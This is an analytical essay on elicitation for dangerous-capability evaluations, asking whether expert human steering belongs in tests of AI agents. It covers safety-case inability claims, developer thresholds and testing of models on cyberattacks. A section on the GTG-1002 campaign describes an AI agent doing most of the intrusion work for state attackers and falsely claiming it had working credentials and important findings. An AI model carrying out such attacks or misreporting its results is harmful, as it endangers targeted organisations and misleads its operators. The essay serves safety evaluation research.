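# Human-assisted AI agents and whether expert help belongs in capability elicitation

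## Inability claims, agent harnesses and the kinds of human help

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, and carrying out AI research without people. Many of these tests use an AI agent, a system in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly running a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reading the output and choosing the next step. If the agent fails the test, the developer may conclude that the model is not dangerous in that respect.

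How strongly a failure supports that conclusion depends partly on who was working with the agent. A real attacker can watch an agent, correct its mistakes and take over where it gets stuck, whereas nobody does this in a fully automated test.

### Inability claims

An inability claim says that a model is acceptably safe because it lacks the capability to cause a specified harm. Such claims are usually part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Safety cases have long been used in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds, illustrated by reasons a robber might not steal a diamond: the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or is not a thief (trustworthiness), or the head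 of the security firm vouches that the diamond is secure (deference). An inability claim has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction on it.

To support the claim, testers first list the strategies by which users, or the AI system itself, could cause the harm. They then design safe proxy tasks, chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out the strategies either. They show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), and they argue that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. They must also show that the model will not gain the ability while in use. Finally, Clymer and colleagues require the testers to be "sufficiently competitive" with users at finding dangerous strategies.

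*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. Each of its risk models combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and the developer argues that the model does not raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string, so success is easy to check. The developer therefore uses puzzle scores as evidence for a claim about what certain people could do in the world with the model's help.

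Developers rely on inability claims mainly while their models are still fairly weak. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will be based on models lacking dangerous capabilities, and that once models cross dangerous thresholds, developers will have to argue that the capabilities will not cause unacceptable harm.

### Why the claim depends on elicitation

One success shows that a model can do something, but a failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have written a poor prompt or supplied the wrong tools. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or human help. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, lists techniques that include prompting the model to break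 a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Its list does not include human help while the agent is working, and whether such help belongs in elicitation is disputed.

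How much effort is enough depends on whom the claim covers. The AI safety non-profit Redwood Research calls a test "human-bounding elicitation" when a team stands in for a human adversary. According to its *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the test is good if the team is more capable than the people it replaces in a comparison of labour and skills. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber and outclass all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to misuse a model. They do not outclass every programmer who might tinker with a published model, but they can keep pace with the terrorists by reading the same published techniques.

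According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a nation state, whose real capabilities are classified. Goemans and colleagues conclude that limited elicitation may be enough for unsophisticated attackers, but that sophisticated ones call for much more. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must use elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model.

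If a model fails even much easier versions of a task, Clymer and colleagues would also count the gap in difficulty as a safety margin, in case testers missed better elicitation techniques. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) are less confident. In *Declare and Justify*, they treat adequate elicitation as one of several core assumptions that regulators should make developers state and defend, and they think developers cannot yet justify many of those assumptions well.

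These standards all cover more than software. If the attacker described in an inability claim could steer an agent skilfully, a team that ran the agent without steering it has not tried as hard as the attacker would.

### How a harness runs an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software that lets it act as an agent. It consists of prompts, tools, memory and a control loop. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, asks in its elicitation guidelines for a harness that at least lets the model reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context (the most text it can take in at once).

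In a hypothetical test, the testers set up an isolated network of a dozen machines that imitates a small company, and place a secret string on a protected server. The harness sends the model a prompt with the goal, the rules and a description of each tool. The model replies with its reasoning and a command, such as one that lists the machines on the network. The harness runs the command inside the test network, adds the output to the record of the exchange and sends the record back to the model, which replies with another command. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this a multi-turn feedback loop. After some hours the record no longer fits in the model's context, so the harness has the model summarise the earlier part before going on. The run ends when the model submits a string or reaches its limit on total text, and a script compares the submission with the secret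 string.

An agent can fail here for reasons that have little to do with hacking skill. The summary may omit a password that the agent found in the first hour. METR's examples of faults include agent code that accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions before they reach the model, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused. A person watching the run could quickly fix either of these faults.

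### Seven kinds of help

People can help an agent at different times, with anything from a working test network to a finished part of the attack.

| Help | When | What it does | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Before the run | Supplies the instruction, the tools and any extra training | An engineer installs a network scanner and explains it in the prompt |
| Repair of the environment | During the run | Restores the intended test conditions | The tester restarts a server that crashed through no action of the agent |
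| Nudge to continue | During the run | Keeps a stalled agent working | The agent stops to ask permission, and the tester types "go on" |
| Hint | During the run | Supplies a fact, or points to one the agent passed over | The tester mentions that a file the agent has already opened deserves a second look |
| Change of strategy | During the run | Moves the effort to another approach | The tester tells the agent to leave the web server and try the office computers |
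| Step done by hand | During the run | Replaces the agent's work on one stage | The tester gains access to one machine and hands control back |
| Checking the result | At or after the end | Separates real success from apparent success | The tester sees that the agent has found a decoy string |

A person needs no knowledge of intrusion to restart a server or type "go on", but does need it to know that the office computers are the better target. METR's guidelines make a related distinction by allowing evaluators to correct only the failures that an attentive non-expert could spot.

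These distinctions are not sharp, though. If the agent says it has finished and the tester replies "go on", the reply is evidence that the answer was wrong, so the nudge works as a hint. Checking a result after the run is only scoring, but it becomes help if the tester then sends the agent back to look for the real string. "Try the office computers" counts as preparation if an engineer puts it in the prompt beforehand, but as help if someone says it during the run, because by then the helper has seen where the agent is stuck and can choose the one sentence it needs.

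### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving vehicles. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user:

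- an operator directs the work and the agent acts on command;
- a collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any point;
- a consultant gives expertise and preferences to an agent that leads;
- an approver steps in only when the agent fails, reaches a risky point or needs permission;
- an observer can watch and switch the agent off, and has no other involvement.

A tester who does a step by hand acts as a collaborator, one who gives a hint is closer to a consultant, and one who types "go on" is an approver.

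Even an agent whose user only observes it depends on other people's work. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) examined XBOW, an AI system for finding security flaws that reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which outsiders report flaws to companies. Its makers advertised that it "requires no human input". Yet people had written its prompts, built and connected its attack tools and designed its decision logic, and the company's security team reviewed its reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that the system was semi-autonomous, though he has an interest in that conclusion because he develops a rival tool. The company said that it reviewed the reports to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, so the review alone does not show that the agent needed help to find the flaws. The agent did still rely on prompts and tools made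 by people, as does Mayoral-Vilches's own system.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) goes further and repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Agents often complete test tasks without human intervention, so this can only be right if "fully" excludes systems whose goals and tools come from people. Other writers use "autonomous" more loosely. In a companion document on autonomous capabilities, METR counts a system as autonomous even if it recruits human help itself by hiring or manipulating people, and even if someone who stole the model set it on the task.

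### Runs, interventions and uplift

Evaluators need to distinguish runs in a way they can check against a transcript, and the simplest way is by what people do during the run. An intervention is one act of human help during a run, such as a hint, a correction, a repaired tool or a step done by hand. In an autonomous run, no human acts between the starting instruction and the end. An assisted run includes at least one intervention. An expert-steered run is an assisted run whose helper has expertise in the task's domain and may direct the agent. If a technician only restarts a server, the run is assisted but not expert-steered. A run that starts from an excellent prompt written by an expert is still autonomous if no one acts after that.

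Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the AI than without it. An uplift trial is an experiment that assigns people at random to work with or without AI access and compares their results. Uplift differs from the gain that an agent gets from human help, because the starting points differ. Write *A* for the success rate of the agent alone, *H* for that of the people alone and *T* for that of the two together. Then

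uplift = *T* − *H*

gain from help = *T* − *A*

In an invented example, an agent alone succeeds in 20% of attempts, experts alone in 60%, and experts with the agent in 70%. The experts add 50 percentage points to the agent's success rate, but the agent adds only 10 to theirs. Novices succeed in 5% of attempts alone and 30% with the same agent, so they add only 10 points to the agent's success rate but get an uplift of 25. The group with the higher assisted success rate can therefore get the smaller uplift.

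Goemans and colleagues allow for all of these set-ups. In their template, people may work with the model through a chat interface, or an agent may attempt the tasks alone or with hints and oversight from an evaluator. They want uplift experiments because these show how far a model lowers the skill an attacker needs, though they are expensive and hard to do well. They want agent tests because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent more capable than the attacker chatting with the model. They leave the choice of set-up for each risk to expert judgement.

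Official guidance does not settle the matter either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), from a group of ten governments and their institutes, says that elicitation need only aim at the level relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, not at a model's upper limit. But it covers automated evaluations and leaves agent tests, expert assessment and uplift studies to other documents. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces a draft that does cover agents, but only in automated benchmarks. Guidelines on other types of evaluation are to follow.

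It remains open whether an agent's failure in autonomous runs can support an inability claim about attackers who would steer, correct and unblock it. The most demanding position is that developers must include expert-steered runs, because a capable attacker would bring the same expertise. Others would test the model alone, so that the result measures the model and not its helper's skill. A compromise lets evaluators repair trivial failures, such as a crashed tool or a needless refusal, but no others. The last position is that human help belongs in controlled uplift trials, which compare people with and without the AI.

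## What danger thresholds say about human help

Developers of advanced models publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. An inability claim about a new model usually means that the model has not reached one of these thresholds, so the right test depends on how the developer worded the threshold. An agent's failure in an autonomous run is direct evidence that the model is below a threshold that describes what a model does alone. The same failure is weaker evidence if the threshold describes what a person can do with the model's help, because nobody in the test used the model as that person would.

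The general definition of a threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers both what a system could help a person achieve and what it could achieve unaided.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cyberattacks

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each area of risk it tracks. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI has committed to halting development until it has specified those safeguards.

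In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- **Zero-day condition.** Equipped with tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop working exploits for them (zero-day exploits) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The exploits must cover all levels of severity. A hardened system is one that its owners have strengthened against intrusion.
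- **Attack condition.** The model can devise novel attack strategies against hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

An expert who steers the agent breaks both conditions, but lesser help may break only one. The zero-day condition limits what people do during the run, so an expert could still write a prompt beforehand that lists the parts of a browser most likely to contain flaws. The same prompt would break the attack condition, because it gives the model more than a goal. A tester who types "go on" to a stalled agent has literally intervened, but has added nothing to the goal. Neither condition makes clear whether a tester may restart a crashed server.

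The High level is less strict about human involvement. A model reaches it if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's two examples are automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Neither example excludes a human operator. A model that lets one analyst do the work of ten has removed a bottleneck, even if the analyst still directs it.

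OpenAI has since explicitly included assistance in its description of High, though the word "assist" does not appear in the framework's own High threshold. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model is at High if it can build zero-day exploits that work remotely on strongly defended systems or "meaningfully assist" people with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Reuters covered the statement in December 2025 in *OpenAI warns upcoming AI models may pose “high” cybersecurity risk*.

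On this reading, zero-day exploits against strong defences can belong to either High or Critical. Critical differs in the range of systems and severities, and in requiring the model to work without people. A model that develops such exploits only with an expert's guidance is at High, however important the targets. OpenAI could treat success in an expert-steered run as a warning that a model is close to Critical, but that success could not by itself meet the definition.

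### The same framework in biology and AI research

OpenAI treats expert help differently in biology, where its High threshold is based on uplift. A model reaches High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

A model reaches the Critical level in biology if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known ones. It also reaches that level if it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat "without human intervention" when connected to laboratory equipment.

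The cyber threshold has no counterpart to the expert condition. If skilled hackers and a model together produced exploits that neither could produce alone, the result would count towards High, whereas a comparable result in biology could put the model at Critical. OpenAI says its concern at the Critical cyber level is that finding and executing exploits for all software could lead to catastrophe from "unilateral actors". That may explain the emphasis on autonomy, since an actor working alone has no team of experts to fill the model's gaps. That reasoning does not cover a state or criminal group that already employs such a team.

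For AI research, OpenAI's High threshold is an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its Critical threshold is fully automated research. One sign OpenAI gives for full automation is a superhuman research agent. Another is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But staff and models working together could also produce that speed-up.

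The framework also calls for evaluations that approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". It lists using the highest system settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, the best available harnesses and, if OpenAI will release the model's weights, fine-tuning. It does not list steering by an expert, although the more intensive tests that OpenAI calls "deep dives" can include human experts who probe the model. OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

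This rule can only apply in part to the Critical cyber level. Testers should prepare the agent as well as the attacker would, but if they then guide it as the attacker would, they are no longer testing what the threshold describes.

### The finding on GPT-5.6 Sol

The distinction mattered in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol High but not Critical in cybersecurity. Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but testers found it "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

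The main evidence came from VulnLMP, an internal test on widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Sol worked in a harness that could keep many lines of investigation going for days. OpenAI counted a crash as a lead and gave stronger credit only for reproducible evidence of a security effect, which a separate verifier controlled.

Sol found credible flaws in how these programs handle memory. It turned some into exploitation primitives, which are building blocks of an attack, such as the ability to read or alter protected memory. It gained this kind of control through one flaw that its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had only been able to use to crash the program. But Sol did not "independently produce a functional full chain exploit", meaning one that links all the steps needed to compromise the target, and OpenAI took this as evidence against rating it Critical.

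Outside tests gave a similar picture:

- Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, gave Sol 197 challenges on current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, including 4 of 67 hard ones and none of the 9 in the top "Elite" class. Its successes did include previously unknown flaws in widely used products.
- The AI Security Institute ran Sol on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise, and Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts. It never completed a second simulation with more security measures, though it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access and instructions to do so.

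None of the cyber tests in the card compares Sol alone with Sol under expert guidance. In its account of VulnLMP, OpenAI writes that Sol worked within campaigns "supervised and redirected over time", which hints at expert help, but it does not say whether people or software did the redirecting. If security experts did, Sol failed to complete an exploit even with some expert help, which makes the negative result stronger than it looks, but if software did, the test gives no information about assisted runs.

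OpenAI says the main bottleneck was "exploit development judgement" rather than breadth of search. Sol struggled to decide which leads deserved deep work, to turn crashes into controlled primitives and to discard bugs that could only crash a program. Experienced exploit developers have this kind of judgement, so a skilled team could let Sol search for leads, then pick out the promising ones and finish the exploits themselves.

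That does not show that the team would succeed, or that Sol would help it much. Finishing an exploit might still take months of expert work, and the team might have found the same flaws without Sol. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to compare the team's results with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that companies begin such an analysis by specifying the attacker and identifying the stages of an attack where AI help would be "necessary or significantly advantageous".

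The card's biology section does include a conclusion about people assisted by the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, combined benchmarks with a manual assessment of Sol as an agent. It concluded that GPT-5.6 could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.

The cyber tests therefore support the claim that Sol fell short of Critical as OpenAI defines it, but not the broader claim that a skilled team using Sol would be unable to break into hardened targets. OpenAI did not make the second claim, and it restricted cyber misuse of Sol because the model was at High.

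### Astra's placement at Critical

A month later, OpenAI could no longer make even the narrower claim about its next model, Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model to meet the threshold.

The tests OpenAI relied on included several in which experts watched Astra attack real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contrasts these with ordinary vulnerability research, in which a human researcher directs the agent, suggests ideas, points it at familiar parts of the target and steers it away from dead ends. In the Astra tests, OpenAI barred its experts from doing any of this and let them supervise only for safety and to validate results. Astra started with a goal,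 the target's source code and builds, common research tools and web access, and could run up to 64 subagents (helper agents working under it).

Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and within 12 hours built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also built a working chain of exploits against a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

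The experts' follow-up request makes the browser result slightly weaker evidence of autonomy than the operating-system test, which involved no such request. If the 41 hours count as one run, the request made it an assisted run. But the experts gave Astra a new target and, as far as OpenAI's account shows, no technique for attacking it.

It is less clear that Astra could do this in "many" critical systems. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while Sol solved 34 of the same set. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of the seven Elite challenges and, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved. OpenAI based the designation on all the evidence, including its own benchmarks, and did not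 state which of the two conditions Astra met.

OpenAI also loosened the wording in its public summaries. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". An agent that needs one expert hint a day fits that description, but does not act "without human intervention". The difference mattered little for Astra's classification because the experts gave no hints, but it could change the classification of a weaker model that succeeds only with a few interventions.

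Barring expert help suited a test meant to show that Astra had reached the threshold, since nobody could credit the exploits to a helper. It also suits testing for the risk that a model attacks systems against its developer's wishes, with no human accomplice. OpenAI's framework lists lack of autonomous capability among the claims that a developer might make about that risk. For malicious users, the Astra card's measure is whether the model reduces "the expertise, time, cost, or operational effort" that an attack requires, for both well-resourced and smaller attackers. A failed autonomous run would provide little evidence about whether the model does this.

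These definitions may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, though the company still used the 2025 definitions for Astra in September.

### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also used both kinds of threshold. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the two thresholds set by the company's October 2024 policy. A model reached the AI research threshold if it could "independently conduct complex AI research tasks typically requiring human expertise". It reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could "meaningfully assist" a person.

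Later changes moved Anthropic's thresholds further from a simple test of autonomy. In March 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially uplift moderately resourced state programmes. A test for that threshold has to represent people with far more skill than novices. At the same time, Anthropic split the research threshold into one for fully automating entry-level research work and another for dramatically accelerating AI development.

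Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the new version lists the thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. An update in April clarified that the research threshold means AI doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Progress at that rate could come from models working alone or with people, so a test of an isolated agent would cover only part of the question. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

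Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes misuse in terms of the help a model gives. It defines cyber risk as that of "models assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack", and uses the same verb for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google accepts the risk of a model below all its thresholds because such a model should lack the capabilities needed to "substantially contribute" to severe harm. This is a broad inability claim, since a model that cannot complete an attack may still contribute substantially to one, for example by finding the flaw that a human team then exploits.

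The table sets these texts side by side. The Anthropic entries are from October 2024.

| Framework and area | Operative words | Whose ability it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | The model alone or with people |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | "without human intervention"; "given only a high level desired goal" | The model alone |
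| OpenAI, biology, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices with the model |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | "enable an expert"; "without human intervention" | Experts with the model, or the model alone |
| Anthropic, AI research | "independently conduct" | The model alone |
| Anthropic, weapons | "meaningfully assist" | A person with the model |
| Google, cyber risk | "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution" | People with the model |

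### Whether testers must match the attacker

The rules on testing are less specific than the thresholds. Google seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that it also assesses the systems others are likely to build with the model. It acknowledges that others may put far more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, and concludes that its evaluations should be conservative. Like OpenAI, it names technical improvements but doesn't say whether an expert should work with the agent during a test.

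AI research is an exception. Google does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into this work than it does, so it may use its own progress in speeding up research as evidence of how close a model is to the threshold. That evidence can include ordinary work in which skilled staff direct and correct the models.

The European Union's code of practice comes closer to a general rule because it requires evaluators to match the elicitation effort of potential misusers. But it does not specify whether the model should work alone or with a person. An expert-steered run would exceed the standard if the relevant misuser is a novice. If the misuser is a professional intrusion team, evaluators who only improve the harness have matched the team's tools but not the guidance it could give the agent.

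## The case for putting experts in the evaluation

A claim that a model can't do a task covers everyone who might use the model, including people who are good at steering an agent. The case for expert-steered runs is that the test should therefore include such a person.

### Testers as stand-ins for the attacker

In human-bounding elicitation, as Redwood Research describes it, a test team plays the attackers, and its best result is treated as an upper limit on what real attackers could do. If real attackers are better than the team at something that affects the result, the limit no longer holds, and a low score may reflect the team's weakness instead of the model's.

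By Redwood's comparison of labour and skill, 100 full-time contractors are an adequate substitute for lone-wolf terrorists. But two engineers with two weeks to test a model would not adequately substitute for a state hacking unit, however good their harness was.

Redwood's definition covers how a person might "interact with" the model, which includes steering an agent, although its examples of what an adversary might do are fine-tuning a model and building a harness for it. A team that builds an excellent harness, starts the run and leaves stops working when an attacker would continue. Its members may be more skilled than the attacker, but they don't use that skill during the run.

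Redwood doubts that a developer could find a substitute for the whole machine-learning research community, which keeps inventing better training methods and harnesses after the test ends. Even the 100 contractors keep up with lone terrorists only if they continue testing.

Redwood therefore suggests that developers forecast improvements and repeat their tests as methods advance. Repeating a test helps while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still respond to a dangerous result. Once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot take them back. OpenAI tried to anticipate this problem with its gpt-oss models. Its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) proposed fine-tuning the models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then estimating the worst-case harm from the result. This fine-tuning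 anticipates what outsiders might do to the model, but it does not supply the judgement of an expert working with it.

Repeated tests also need helpers with up-to-date skills, since attackers are getting better at using agents. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described how quickly this happened in 2025. In March, attackers were copying and pasting from chatbots to try to build malware. By September, one group was using agents for most of the work of breaking into organisations. A test team that imitated the March attackers well would have been a poor substitute for the September group.

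### Matching the helper to the attacker

The AI Security Institute uses elicitation to model different kinds of attacker. It says attackers may differ in technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, in the expertise needed to write good prompts and assess the outputs, and in access to computing power for complex set-ups such as teams of agents. Testers can provide most of this before a run begins, but they cannot assess outputs the agent has not yet produced. An attacker with the expertise to assess outputs would do so throughout the run.

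In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to choose the attacker before designing the test. They distinguish a model that lets security experts create cyber weapons previously available only to states from one that lets programmers without a security background create automated attack tools. In their worked example, the attackers are software developers employed at critical infrastructure sites, who already know something about their employer's network. The evaluators therefore need not test whether the model can scout the network from outside. Instead, they test whether it can write code that spreads between machines and causes damage, and they set the danger threshold at success in 10% of attempts.

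An agent tested alone on the same network, with no briefing, would have to discover what the insider already knows. If it got stuck there, the evaluators would learn little about the threat they had chosen. Gekker and colleagues avoid this by narrowing the task. A helper playing the insider could also supply the missing knowledge as the agent needs it, which is useful when the evaluators cannot predict where the agent will get stuck.

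The table applies this approach to four invented cases.

| Attacker covered by the claim | What the attacker adds during a run | Suitable helper |
|---|---|---|
| Novice working alone | Time and persistence | A non-expert who can keep the agent going |
| Employee without security training | Knowledge of the target | Someone who knows the test network but not how to attack it |
| Criminal group with one experienced hacker | Judgement about which leads to follow | One security expert with comparable hours |
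| State intrusion team | Several specialists and a long campaign | A team of specialists, which testers may be unable to match |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that test conditions reflect, as far as is practical, the conditions in which people will use the model, which it calls external validity. The network's advice is about automated tests, but the reasoning also applies to the people in an assisted run.

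It also recommends that evaluators not refine their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result, because the score would then overstate what the model can do on new ones. For the same reason, a helper should know the field but not the answer to the test question. A security expert who wrote the test puzzle, for example, could inflate the score by steering the agent towards a solution that no attacker would know.

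### How the operators of GTG-1002 used Claude

Anthropic has published evidence that at least one capable group of attackers left most of the work to its AI agents but had people make the main decisions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

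Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. The human operators:

- chose the targets;
- approved the move from scouting to attack;
- authorised the use of stolen credentials;
- decided which data to take and keep.

In a shorter summary, Anthropic wrote that people had to intervene only at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

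Those minutes could still matter, because Claude was not a reliable judge of its own success. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic concluded that the operators had to check all of Claude's claimed results carefully, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. According to Klein, Claude did not start probing a target's systems until a person had reviewed its list of them. In an autonomous run, an agent with the same fault could waste the rest of its budget trying to use a password that does not work.

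However, Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest and most labour-intensive part for the attackers was building the framework that ran Claude. An evaluator could do the same preparation and still test the agent in autonomous runs. The approvals are harder to classify. An operator who only types "go ahead" supplies no technical knowledge, but one who rejects a false finding or sends the agent back to work does direct it. GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence that real attackers intervene, but weaker evidence that they succeed because they apply expertise when they do.

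Other experts doubted parts of Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, objected that it gave no technical traces of the intrusions and that existing tools could do what it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms and research labs. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* quotes Michal Wozniak, an independent researcher, who called the claims "fancy automation, nothing else". Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know "how often humans had to intervene".

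If people did more of the work than Anthropic estimates, the operation is a stronger argument for including them in tests. But Easterly's point also makes the operation harder to use as a model for a test, because without a record of the human interventions, evaluators cannot tell how much help to give, or what kind.

A more recent case is suggestive but no more conclusive. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a skilled operator's autonomous agent compromised none of its targets in 2026, while the operator's manual attacks on other targets succeeded. Because the targets and the security flaws differed, the case does not show that the agent would have succeeded with human steering.

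### If an expert and an agent fail together

Expert-steered runs might also show what the agent can't do alone, since an agent that fails even with an expert's help should also fail without it.

As before, write *A* for the success rate of the agent alone and *T* for that of the expert and agent together, and let *c* be the success rate at which the developer considers the capability dangerous. The argument is then:

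1. In expert-steered runs, the success rate is below the dangerous level: *T* < *c*.
2. Help never lowers performance: *A* ≤ *T*.
3. The agent alone is therefore also below the dangerous level: *A* < *c*.

If a more skilled helper is never worse than a less skilled one, an agent that fails a task with expert help would also fail it when helped by a less expert attacker. A developer could then use one demanding set of tests to support a claim about novices, criminal groups and the agent acting alone.

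People who make this argument often leave the second step unstated, and it is not always true. An ideal expert would never lower the agent's performance, because they could stay silent whenever their advice would not help. Real experts do not always know when to stay silent, and might call the agent off a lead that would have worked or push it towards a familiar technique that does not suit the target. Experiments have found that human involvement can lower performance, so evaluators cannot assume that *A* ≤ *T*.

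The number of attempts matters too. Experts are expensive, so testers will probably do far fewer expert-steered runs than autonomous ones. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of autonomous runs and 5% of expert-steered runs. Help clearly improves its performance. But if each run is independent, the chance of at least one success is:

- five expert-steered runs: 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%
- 500 autonomous runs: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

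The testers would probably see the expert fail all five attempts, while an attacker who could run 500 autonomous attempts would almost certainly succeed. For a fair comparison, the testers would have to consider what each kind of attacker could achieve with a realistic number of attempts.

The simplest remedy is to run the agent both autonomously and with expert steering. The autonomous runs measure *A* directly, so the developer does not need to infer it from *T*. The expert-steered runs are still useful because they measure how far a skilled person can get with the agent, which the autonomous runs leave out. The case for including experts therefore does not depend on the a fortiori argument.

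### Attackers without experts, and experts without a need for AI

One objection to expert-steered runs is that few attackers have an expert to help them. If a developer is mainly worried about amateurs, success in an expert-steered run is weak evidence of what an amateur could do, and the developer might restrict a useful model without good reason. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict evaluations can impose unnecessary constraints and leave evaluators less trusted when a real risk appears.

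This objection is a good reason to choose the helper carefully, but not to leave experts out of every test. It mainly applies to successful runs. If the expert-steered runs fail, the expert's presence has not made the model look more dangerous than it is. If they succeed, the developer can repeat them with a less skilled helper to see whether an amateur could do the same.

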